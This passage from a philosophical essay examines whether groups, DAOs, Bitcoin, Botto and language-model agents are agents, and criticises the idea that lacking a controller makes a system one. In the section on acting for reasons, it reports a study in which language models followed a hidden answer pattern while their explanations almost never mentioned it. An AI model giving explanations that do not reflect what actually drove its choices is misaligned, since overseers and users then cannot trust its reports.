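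The choice of premises can change the decision. If the fund voted only on whether the sculptor was both good enough and affordable, it would turn her down. List and Pettit acknowledge that people often disagree about which questions are basic. The basic questions must also be independent of one another, or the votes on them can conflict. Dietrich and Mongin (2007) worked out when links among the premises, or between premises and other propositions, bring back dictatorship or oligarchy.

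A group that decides questions one after another, and treats earlier decisions as binding, uses something like a premise-based procedure without having chosen its premises. If the art fund votes on *p* and then *q*, it must accept "*p* and *q*", which gives it Ana's view. If it votes on *p* and then "*p* and *q*", it accepts the first and rejects the second, so it must reject *q*, which gives it Ben's view. If it votes on *q* and then "*p* and *q*", it must reject *p*, which gives it Cal's view. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose which member's view the group adopts, without casting a vote or changing anyone's mind.

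### A view that no member holds

A premise-based procedure can even lead a group to a conclusion that every member rejects. List and Pettit describe a company owned by its workers, who are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They have agreed to buy it only if the danger is serious, the guard would work, and everyone can bear the loss of pay. Suppose there are three workers, and each doubts a different condition but accepts the other two. Each condition therefore has majority support, so the company buys the guard, although all three workers think it shouldn't.

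In a second imaginary company, the three workers reject all three conditions. As in the first company, all three oppose buying the guard, but this time the company doesn't buy it. Someone who knew only what each worker thought about buying the guard couldn't tell what either company would do. The workers' views still determine the company's, but the company's view on one question can depend on what the workers think about other questions.

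An organisation that keeps its judgments coherent sometimes has to depart from what its members think on a particular issue, so one can't work out its view just by asking them about that issue. This is an important part of List and Pettit's case for group agents. Pettit contrasts such groups with those described by the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in which the members authorise someone to speak for them all. Pettit thinks that calling a Hobbesian group an agent adds nothing to what one could say about individuals.

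The "no ventriloquist" test is partly right. When a group has a dictator, the dictator's coherence is enough to explain the group's, and there is little reason to look for another agent. A coherent group without a dictator must get its coherence from something else, such as its procedures and its members' efforts to follow them. But the absence of a controller is useful evidence only if we already know that the group is coherent, because a group that votes separately on every question may have neither a controller nor a single point of view.

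A view that no member holds isn't necessarily the group's own, either. Neither of the Ouija players who spelled HENRY had decided on that name, but the board didn't believe anything about Henry. List adds that if we can't explain what certain organisations do without treating them as agents, we have a provisional reason to think they are agents, just as we have reason to believe in gravity because physics relies on it. Economists explain firms as trying to maximise profit, and students of the Cold War explain the United States and the Soviet Union as rivals responding to each other's moves. Treating a random collection of pedestrians as an agent doesn't help explain what they do. List also excludes workers on strike, because we can explain their joint action by what each of them is trying to do.

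### Groups as a kind of AI

List suggests that a group agent is a special case of artificial intelligence that runs on "social" rather than electronic hardware. He borrows the term "social software" from Rohit Parikh, who used it for institutions and procedures, such as voting systems, that can be understood as computations carried out by people. Group agents and electronic AI systems both combine information from several sources, need some coherence as a whole, and have to revise their beliefs when circumstances change. List thinks something is an agent because of how it works rather than what it is made of, so neurons, chips and committees could all support one.

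List also recognises a difference between group agents and AI systems. People are parts of a group agent, and its attitudes depend on theirs, so the group might be nothing more than its members. List needs the impossibility theorems to answer that worry. People usually only build or operate an AI system, much as parents bring up a child, so there is less reason to think that its attitudes are just theirs. He accepts that he has no similar theorem for AI but thinks he doesn't need one. He still needs evidence that a particular system has attitudes at all, and showing that it is separate from people doesn't provide that evidence.

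A DAO partly fits both descriptions. Its voters are people, but a program counts their votes and carries out the result. If the voters are parts of the DAO, its coherence is the kind of problem List and Pettit studied. If the program alone is the system, the votes are inputs to it.

List does not think that human involvement prevents a group or an AI system from being an agent. A person may share the blame for what a group does by carrying out its decisions, by authorising them as a director or owner might, or by designing the organisation. The people who operate or design an AI system may share the blame for what it does in similar ways. List gives the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. List thinks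 that holding the company itself responsible could have closed this gap in responsibility.

### Are there only individuals?

In *The Ontology of Collective Action*, the philosopher Kirk Ludwig argues that talking about what groups do commits us only to the existence of individual agents. "We built a boat" can mean that each of us built one, or that each of us, and nobody else, contributed to building a single boat. Neither reading requires a group agent in addition to the individual builders.

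Ludwig extends this to institutions. He argues that "the Supreme Court" is a description that can pick out different people at different times, much as "the president" does. In 1954 the US Supreme Court reversed its 1896 ruling that racial segregation was constitutional, though no judge had taken part in both decisions. The Court itself might therefore seem to have been the agent both times, but on Ludwig's account the judges of 1954 overturned what an earlier set of judges had decided. In a review that shares its title with Ludwig's later book, *From Plural to Institutional Agency*, Bratman describes the book's aim as finding continuities between two people painting a house together and the actions of corporations and nation states.

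The discursive dilemma looks like a counterexample to this account, and Johannes Himmelreich used it as one. In his version, three judges must convict a defendant if majorities agree that there was a valid contract, that he broke it and that the court followed due process. Each judge rejects a different one of the three claims, so the court finds the defendant guilty although no judge thinks he is. The court therefore seems to have done something that none of the judges did.

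Ludwig (2017), in *Plural Action Sentences and Logical Form*, replies that "finds him guilty" has two meanings here. It can mean that a judge who has privately considered the evidence believes the defendant is guilty. It can also mean an official finding, which results from a procedure that takes several people. The judges all agreed to the procedure and intended to convict if the votes on the three claims supported it. They convicted him together, although each personally thought the evidence was insufficient.

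This explains the conviction well, and it also fits the case of the workers who bought the guard. It shows that a surprising result from a single vote is weak evidence for a group agent. List could accept this and reply that his case rests on how an organisation behaves over time. A court has to fit new rulings to hundreds of old ones, many of which its present members would have decided differently. Lawyers predict its decisions partly by asking what it is committed to. Ludwig could answer that talk of a court's commitments is only a convenient summary of what many judges intend. Roth (2014), in *Indispensability, the discursive dilemma, and groups with minds of their own*, asks whether talk of a group's purposes is really talk about individuals, and grammar alone seems unlikely to settle that question.

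Ludwig's treatment of a thought experiment by Ned Block suggests that his account of "we" sentences doesn't rule out a collective that is an agent in its own right. Block imagined the people of China organised so that together they did the work of a single human mind and controlled a body. Suppose the body butters some toast, while the people involved have only pressed buttons. Ludwig argues that if functionalism is true, meaning that having a mind is a matter of having the right functional organisation, this system would be an individual agent, and it wouldn't matter that its parts were agents too. Someone who thinks a DAO is such a collective still has to show that it is organised in the right way, and a vote whose result surprises everyone isn't enough to show that.

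Another objection is that a voting rule is a device, not a mind. The art fund's premise-based procedure needs only two vote counters and a circuit that outputs yes when both counts are majorities. The circuit can give an answer that most voters reject, but it doesn't have an opinion about sculpture. List and Pettit could reply that the agent would be the whole organisation, including the people who gather evidence, apply the rule and act on the result. The organisation could have an opinion even though the rule has none, just as a person can have an opinion even though no single neuron does.

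The reply is fair, but it makes the theorems less useful as evidence. A rule that always produces consistent answers could belong to an organisation with aims or to a machine that prints the answers and does nothing with them. Organisations' ability to respond when their judgments conflict seems more telling. The political party in List and Pettit's example can cut other spending in September, or go back and abandon its tax cut. If it reliably does one or the other because of the conflict, it does something the circuit doesn't.

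### A DAO that votes on each proposal separately

DAOs usually ask their members to vote for or against one proposal at a time. *DAO-AI* (2025) collected 3,383 proposals from eight large DAOs, and 2,944 (87%) were put to this kind of vote. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) likewise reports that members vote to approve or reject most proposals. If such a DAO applies the same threshold to every proposal, it comes close to meeting systematicity. Its voting rule then doesn't ensure that its decisions are consistent with one another, unless someone holds enough votes to be a dictator.

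Suppose a DAO has 100 ether and votes on three proposals. One gives 40 ether to a gallery, another gives 40 to an artists' residency, and the third requires the DAO always to keep 40 in reserve. A third of the voters want both grants and no reserve, another third want the gallery and the reserve, and the rest want the residency and the reserve. The DAO could afford what any one voter wants, but all three proposals pass with two-thirds of the vote, and paying both grants would leave only 20 ether.

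The outcome depends on how the proposals become code. If the reserve is only a statement of policy, the program pays both grants and the DAO breaks its own rule. If the program enforces the reserve, it pays whichever grant comes up first and blocks the other. The DAO would then keep its reserve, but the result would depend on the order of the payments, which no voter may have considered.

In DAOs that vote on the blockchain, according to *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026), the smart contract typically checks whether a proposal has met the voting rule and, if so, certifies it for execution. This check doesn't cover whether the proposal fits with earlier ones. A certified proposal can sometimes still be withdrawn before the program executes it, as happened to nine proposals in the DAO Aave. Other DAOs rely on a trusted entity, often a wallet that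 requires signatures from several well-known stakeholders. Those people could refuse to carry out a grant that broke the reserve rule, much as company directors might. The DAO would be more coherent, but a small group could overrule its members.

Under a premise-based procedure, members would avoid this by settling the size of the reserve first and then choosing among the grants it allows. More complicated decisions would require votes on reasons, which a yes-or-no vote doesn't record. *Verifiable Off-Chain Governance* (2025) criticises such votes for discarding members' reasoning and the conditions on which they would support a proposal, and recommends letting members rank options and make their support conditional. That would give a DAO more information, but somebody would still have to choose how to combine it.

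The theorems don't apply to every vote. A DAO's proposals may be unrelated, and its members may be expressing preferences rather than judging what is true. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) points out that when there is no correct decision, voting is at least partly a way of combining preferences. Botto's weekly vote on a picture probably combines preferences too. Choosing a single winner can't produce a contradiction, but it also provides little evidence about whether Botto or its DAO has a lasting point of view.

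Members can also repair conflicts that the rule allows. Someone might notice that the two grants and the reserve are incompatible and propose a smaller reserve. Others might vote for it because they want the DAO to keep its commitments, even if they opposed one of the grants. A DAO whose members regularly did this would have a better claim to a point of view than one that merely carried out the result of each vote. Software could do some of this by comparing new proposals with old ones and sending conflicts back for another vote. If List is right that agency can run on social or electronic hardware, it wouldn't matter in principle whether people or programs noticed the conflict, as long as the DAO then changed what it did.

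## What makes a system an agent, and do decentralised systems qualify?

List defines an agent as something that represents the world, has goals and acts on them. Some philosophers require more than this, and others less. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, also notes a tension between philosophers and AI researchers, as the latter often call a program an agent without assuming it has subjective experience or moral responsibility. A DAO or a swarm of bees can therefore be an agent on one account but not on another. The relevant question for the "no ventriloquist" test is whether any account makes the absence of a controller decisive.

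### Acting for reasons

On the most demanding accounts, agents act for reasons. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man pumping poisoned water into the tank of a house. He is moving his arm, working the pump, filling the tank and poisoning the residents. He can tell you why he is moving his arm, but if you ask why he is casting an odd shadow on the rocks behind him, he may say he hadn't noticed. Anscombe counts all of this as one action, which is intentional under the descriptions for which it makes sense to ask him his reason.

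Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that the reason for an action must also cause it. A man whose rich aunt is ill may have two reasons to visit her, kindness and money, but go only for the money. In 1971 Davidson added that a person is the agent of an act if it is intentional under at least one description. If someone deliberately empties a cup of coffee that she thinks is tea, she is the agent of spilling the coffee, even though she didn't intend to spill coffee.

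When the Ouija pointer spelled out HENRY, the players intended to play and to rest their fingers on it, but the tiny pushes that moved it were probably not intentional under any description. If so, by this standard, nobody spelled HENRY. The spelling would be an event without an agent, since the absence of a person in charge doesn't make the board an agent.

A language-model agent is harder to classify because it will answer if you ask why it did something. By Davidson's standard, a plausible answer counts only if the reason it gives produced the action. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions whose correct answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on new questions, and their written explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. People also misreport their reasons, so this doesn't prove that the models had none.

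Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that AI systems at the time couldn't act intentionally because they had no mental states, whether those are understood as useful interpretations of behaviour or as representations inside the system. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, thinks one can reasonably say that a program that learns from rewards acts for reasons if it uses a model of its surroundings to work out where its actions would lead. A soldier who digs a trench under orders still acts for a reason, and neither Semler nor Butlin makes the verdict depend on whether somebody controls the system.

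### Guiding one's own movements

Many animals seem to act without being able to give reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency accepts that beings incapable of intentional action seem able to show genuine agency. Harry Frankfurt agreed, and in *The Problem of Action* (1978) he compared a spider walking across the ground with a spider whose legs a boy is moving with strings. The legs may move in the same way, but only the first spider is moving them. Frankfurt argued that a creature acts when it guides its own movements, and that a movement can serve a purpose without being an action. For example, it is useful that your pupils widen in the dark, but you aren't acting when they do, because a mechanism in your eyes guides them.

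Frankfurt's spider on strings is a puppet, but the absence of strings isn't enough to make a spider walk, since a dead spider has none either. The example therefore supports the "no ventriloquist" test less than it may seem to.

Frankfurt also described a driver whose car is coasting downhill. She is happy with its speed and direction, so she does nothing, but she is still guiding the car because she is ready to correct it. By the same reasoning, makers who watch a system, approve of its outputs and could step in might be guiding it even if they never do. This seems to conflict with Frankfurt's earlier story about Black, who stands ready to intervene while Jones acts for himself. The difference is that Jones, unlike the car, makes up his own mind. So we have to know whether a system is an agent before we can say whether someone who is ready to step in is guiding it.

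Some accounts of agency require more than guidance. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) describes agents as systems that things can be "up to", and discusses Helen Steward, who argues that even the simplest animal agents could not exist in a fully determined world. If she is right, Bitcoin's rules could never amount to an agent, because the network relies on every computer getting the same result when checking a block.

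### Norms of one's own

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde set three conditions for agency that don't require reasons or even a brain. A bacterium meets all of them. It is an individual, because it makes the membrane separating it from the water. It is a source of its own activity, because it swims, while a leaf only drifts. It has norms of its own, because its swimming can go well or badly for it, and it will die if it finds no food.

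The condition of individuality requires the system to mark itself off from its surroundings. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) explains that if an outside agent drew the boundary, something would have to draw that agent's boundary too, and so on without end.

Bitcoin does badly here. In August 2017 a dispute about block size split its record into two versions with the same history up to that day, and people and currency exchanges settled which would keep the name. Its norms are doubtful too. Nakamoto chose ten minutes as the usual time between blocks, but Bitcoin would probably have done just as well with twelve. Merkle might reply that Bitcoin's real norm is to stay valuable enough for people to keep it alive, but its rules neither detect the price of a bitcoin nor respond to it.

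A bacterium still meets all three conditions when an experimenter leads it around a dish with sugar, so having a controller doesn't disqualify it. Language-model agents have more trouble with the third condition. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) distinguishes autonomy in means, which is freedom to choose how to reach a given goal, from autonomy in ends, which involves generating one's own goals. An agent that plans a trip for you may have a lot of autonomy in means but none in ends.

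### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's account is less demanding. He argued that we can predict what something will do from its physics, from what its designer built it to do, or from what it would be rational for it to do given the beliefs and desires we attribute to it. He called the last the intentional stance. Anything whose behaviour this stance reliably predicts is an agent of a kind, although Dennett thought attributions of belief and desire pick out real patterns in behaviour. A Martian who predicted a stockbroker's every movement from physics would miss that she would have bought the same shares by telephone if her computer had crashed.

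Saying that a swarm wants a roomy hollow lets you predict where it will go without following each scout. Describing Bitcoin as wanting a block every ten minutes is much less useful, because anyone who has read its rules can already predict what it will do.

The stance can seem too generous, because it even works on a ventriloquist's dummy. During the act, you can predict the dummy's remarks quite well by treating it as vain and rude. Dennett could reply that the predictions fail as soon as the performer leaves, and that treating the performer as the agent works in more situations. That reply is good, but it doesn't apply to Block's machine, which keeps talking sensibly after its programmers have gone. If the machine isn't an agent, agency requires more than successful prediction, even when no ventriloquist is present.

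### Accounts written with machines in mind

Recent writers have tried to find room for machines without calling everything an agent. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, draws on existing theories for an account that allows detailed comparisons. It has five dimensions:

- **Goal-directedness:** aiming for certain states in many situations and maintaining them despite disturbance.
- **Autonomy:** starting to behave without someone's intervention and, at higher levels, relying on what one has learned instead of what a designer built in.
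- **Efficacy:** affecting the world without someone else's help.
- **Planning:** making decisions that depend on one another over time.
- **Intentionality:** acting for reasons.

Dung treats minimal goal-directedness as the condition for being an agent at all, and understands it much as Dennett does. A chess program has it but a pocket calculator doesn't, because a calculator doesn't keep trying to reach any state. The other four dimensions of agency are independent of one another, so a system can be an agent with very little autonomy. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with her eyes, is an agent despite lacking efficacy.

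Dung also considers a robot that chooses all its movements at random. It passes the "no ventriloquist" test because nobody intervenes in its behaviour and it affects the world by itself. But it has no goals, so on this account it isn't an agent.

Dung thinks Butlin's reward-learning programs show only an advanced form of goal-directedness. To act for reasons of its own, a system might also have to represent them as reasons, reflect on them, and approve or reject them. He leaves open whether a system could have reasons of its own in some simpler way.

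Joyce Chai and Peter Railton, in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper, list seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. They regard a sponge larva that swims towards light and a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room as low-level agents, but not a grain of sand in a current. They define autonomy as using the other six capacities without outside control, and they identify agents by those six alone. Showing that a system has no controller therefore does not show whether it has any of the six.

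Whether a system is an agent may also depend on how it learns. In supervised learning, a program learns to match examples of correct answers. In reinforcement learning, it learns which outputs bring rewards. Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that only reinforcement learning produces agents, because only it is sensitive to what outputs are good for. Botto seems to have some of each. Its taste model learns to predict votes, which is closer to supervised learning, but its prompt generator changes according to how well its pictures do.

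Some definitions do include the absence of control. According to *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders required in 2004 that an artificial agent interact with its environment, function without direct external control, and learn from past interactions, but not that it have goals. Even by this standard, lacking a controller is only one of three conditions, and the worm Slammer fails because it never learned anything. *Active Inference* (2026) argues that AI researchers have relied too heavily on autonomy and goal-directedness, which can't provide everything people want from a concept of agency.

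### Do observers make something an agent?

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, think all these accounts are mistaken to treat agency as something a system has. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue that agency is a status people give one another, and sometimes machines, in particular social settings. They cite a study by Fabian Anicker and Golo Flaßhoff in which some people who talked to chatbots came to see them as agents and others didn't. On this view, sociologists should ask when people start treating something as an agent and holding it to account.

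This helps explain why the test is persuasive. When people see a sensible picture or sentence and can't find anyone behind it, they tend to credit whatever is left. Timaite and Castelle also warn that companies stand to benefit from this, because calling a product an agent can shift blame away from the people who made it.

But people can be wrong about who did something. The students at the Ouija board thought their partner was moving the pointer, although the partner had let go. If agency were only a matter of attribution, it would be hard to explain what the students got wrong. Timaite and Castelle could say that the students would change their attribution once they learned the facts. They probably would, but this suggests that attributions are meant to track who was actually moving the pointer.

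The sociologist Bruno Latour counted anything that makes a difference, even a door closer, as an actor. This definition is too broad for the test, just as Cooren's idea that a pile of essays can speak is.

### Bitcoin's difficulty rule

Other researchers have looked for agents by experiment. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose roughly that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock may happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A shop that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

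Their main example is a mouse on ice, with a square to its left and another to its right. It ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

compared with 0.3 if it heads left. Now suppose someone changes the setup so that the cheese is on the right only 10% of the time. Heading right now succeeds only 30% of the time, so a mouse that has had a chance to learn this will head left. The experimenters can also change the ice so that the mouse usually slips. If it changes direction again, that is further evidence that it was heading right in order to get the cheese.

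Bitcoin's difficulty rule looks like the behaviour of something with a goal. The network is supposed to produce a block every ten minutes, or 2,016 blocks in two weeks. After every 2,016 blocks, it resets the difficulty of mining:

new difficulty = old difficulty × (two weeks ÷ time taken).

In a single adjustment, the difficulty can't rise to more than four times its old value or fall below a quarter of it. If the last 2,016 blocks took only one week, the difficulty doubles, and with the same computing power the next 2,016 will take two weeks. In 2021, after China drove out its miners, the difficulty fell by about 28% in one adjustment because the previous 2,016 blocks had taken more than nineteen days.

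To apply the test, suppose higher difficulty made blocks come faster. This could happen if investors saw high difficulty as a sign of security, so that each doubling attracted enough new miners to quadruple the computing power. Each block would then need twice as many guesses, but miners would guess four times as fast. If 2,016 blocks took a week, the rule would double the difficulty, and the next 2,016 would take three and a half days. It would then quadruple the difficulty, and the next batch would take 21 hours. The one after that would take just over five hours.

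An agent that wanted ten-minute blocks and could see this happening would lower the difficulty, but the rule would keep raising it. Developers would have to write a new rule and persuade people to install it, so the ability to adapt lies with the developers, not the rule.

Something similar happened to Bitcoin Cash, the currency that split from Bitcoin in 2017. Its developers had added an emergency rule that cut the mining difficulty by 20% whenever blocks were coming very slowly. Some miners began to leave, wait for the cuts, and return when mining was easy, so blocks came far too slowly, then far too quickly. The rule was causing the swings it was supposed to prevent, but it couldn't respond to that. The developers replaced it after about three months.

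Kenton and colleagues also conclude that a thermostat alone isn't an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is. If the heater started cooling the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was too cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most programs that learn from rewards and then stop learning.

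The "no ventriloquist" test has a problem if a system's makers supply its ability to adapt, because removing them then makes the system less of an agent. If everyone who could rewrite Bitcoin's rules disappeared, Bitcoin would be freer from control than ever, but less able to cope if mining difficulty stopped working as it does now.

One could count Bitcoin's developers, miners and users as parts of Bitcoin. This larger system would adapt, but it isn't clear that it would be a single agent, because its members often want different things. The test doesn't help much here, because it wrongly counts a person and a robot who share a goal as one agent, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. Under the test, a crowd of people who share an aim might also count as one agent.

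### Does it depend on where you draw the line?

The answer for Bitcoin also depends on what counts as its policy. The formula never changes, but the current difficulty changes whenever miners join or leave, so Bitcoin seems to pass if the difficulty is its policy. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes a similar objection to the mouse example, pointing out that one can draw essentially the same causal model in two ways and the test finds an agent in only one.

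Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this problem is unavoidable. They start from a version of Barandiaran and colleagues' account with four conditions, and argue that someone has to make a choice before applying each one:

- **Boundary.** If a person is holding a stick, you can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
- **Source of action.** Whether an action begins in the system can depend on which causes you include in your model of it.
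- **Goals.** You can describe a broken thermostat stuck at 20° as wanting the room to be at 20°, and a rock as wanting to convince everyone that it is a rock. You need some further principle to rule out such silly goals.
- **Adaptation.** If a program always gives the same output for the same input, you can say that it adapts to its inputs or that it never changes.

They call a set of these choices a reference frame and conclude that agency always depends on one. They describe the choices as arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical, not a formal proof, and they leave open how to choose a frame.

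Whether a system is an agent can depend on the frame without being arbitrary. A passenger on a train is stationary relative to the train and moving relative to the ground, and neither is a matter of opinion. Some frames are also better than others. A frame in which a rock wants to convince people that it is a rock doesn't help you predict anything about the rock. It is therefore still worth asking whether Bitcoin is an agent.

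Systems can also be compared by the range of changes they can cope with. Bitcoin's rule copes when the number of miners changes, but it would fail if raising the difficulty sped up block production instead of slowing it. A person who adjusted the difficulty by hand could cope with both. This comparison holds whether one calls the formula or the current difficulty the policy.

Frame-dependence causes more trouble when people change frames partway through an argument. If Bitcoin is only the program, its creator has gone and no one person controls it, but it doesn't adapt when difficulty starts having the opposite effect. If Bitcoin includes the people, it adapts very well, but only because they are still running it. Someone who leaves the people out to show that Bitcoin has no controller, then includes them to show how cleverly it responds, has described two different systems. The same goes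 for Botto and its voters. Anyone who uses the test should therefore say where the system ends and keep to that boundary throughout.

### Six systems compared

The table gives a boundary for each system and applies five of the accounts to it. "Disputed" marks cells where a reasonable person could give a different answer.

| System | Acts for reasons | Guides its own behaviour | Own boundary, activity and norms | Intentional stance helps | Passes the causal test |
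|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin (the rules and the record, without the people) | No. It has nothing like a belief or a desire. | Disputed. It corrects the speed of blocks, but much as a pupil adjusts to light. | Disputed. It pays for its own upkeep, but people decide which record is Bitcoin. | Disputed. It keeps returning to ten-minute blocks, but the formula already predicts that. | No. The formula stays the same if difficulty has the opposite effect. |
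| Ouija group (two players and the board) | No. Neither player meant to spell the word. | Disputed. The players steer the pointer together without knowing it. | No. The group does nothing to keep itself in existence. | Disputed. It helps once the first letters suggest a word. | Disputed. Players who saw someone turn the board would probably adjust, but not in order to spell a word they had chosen. |
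| Honeybee swarm | No. It can't consider why it prefers one site. | Yes. It steers itself to the site its scouts have chosen. | Yes. It holds itself together, and a bad home can kill it. | Yes. Its need for a good home predicts where it will go. | Disputed. It responds if two boxes change places, but not if small hollows become better for the winter. |
| Botto (the software and its weekly retraining, without the voters) | Disputed. It can publish reasons for a choice, but they may not be what produced it. | Disputed. It selects pictures, but voters usually choose the winner. | No. Voters set its standards, and the DAO keeps it running. | Yes. Its pictures change as if it wanted votes. | Yes. If voters' tastes reversed, retraining would change its pictures. |
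| Premise-based committee (the members and their rules) | Disputed. List would say yes, but Ludwig would say that only the members act. | Yes, if it checks the results of its decisions and responds. | Disputed. It can set its own aims, but only through its members. | Yes. Its past commitments help to predict its decisions. | Yes. Its members would vote differently if their commissions began to fail. |
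| Language-model agent (the model, its loop and its tools) | Disputed. Semler denied this of the models of early 2025. | Yes. It checks the results of its commands and tries again. | No. Other people usually set its goals and pay for its computing. | Yes. Its task predicts what it will do better than its code does. | Disputed. It can change its approach during a task, but its weights stay the same. |

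Drawing the system boundaries differently would change some of the cells. For example, the committee's voting rule, taken without its members, would fail the causal test, and Botto would do better on several columns if its voters counted as part of it.

The last cell is disputed because a language model can adapt without further training. If the functions of two of an agent's commands were swapped, a capable agent would probably notice from the results and start using each in place of the other. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* counts this as adaptation, although nothing inside the model has changed. Kenton and colleagues wouldn't count a frozen policy as an agent, but a policy that can respond to surprises behaves very differently from a thermostat.

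Bitcoin comes closest of the six to having no controller, but it has no clear yes in any column. The committee and the language-model agent do much better, even though the members can overrule the committee and a user can usually stop the agent. Six examples can't establish a general rule, but nothing in these six suggests that a system becomes more of an agent as people lose control of it.

### Agency and moral status

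Even a clear yes in every column wouldn't show that a system is conscious. Dung deliberately defines agency without mentioning experience, so a being could in principle have the highest level of agency and feel nothing. Chai and Railton see little reason to think that existing AI agents have experiences. They point out that the law already holds corporations accountable without assuming they have unified minds or moral emotions.

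Moral agents, who can do wrong, are also different from moral patients, whom others can wrong. Semler argues that a moral agent needn't be conscious. But Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, suggests that sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, is arguably enough to make something a moral patient and may also be necessary. A company can plan for decades but presumably feels nothing, while a newborn baby can suffer before it can plan. Dung leaves open whether agency could add to a being's moral status.
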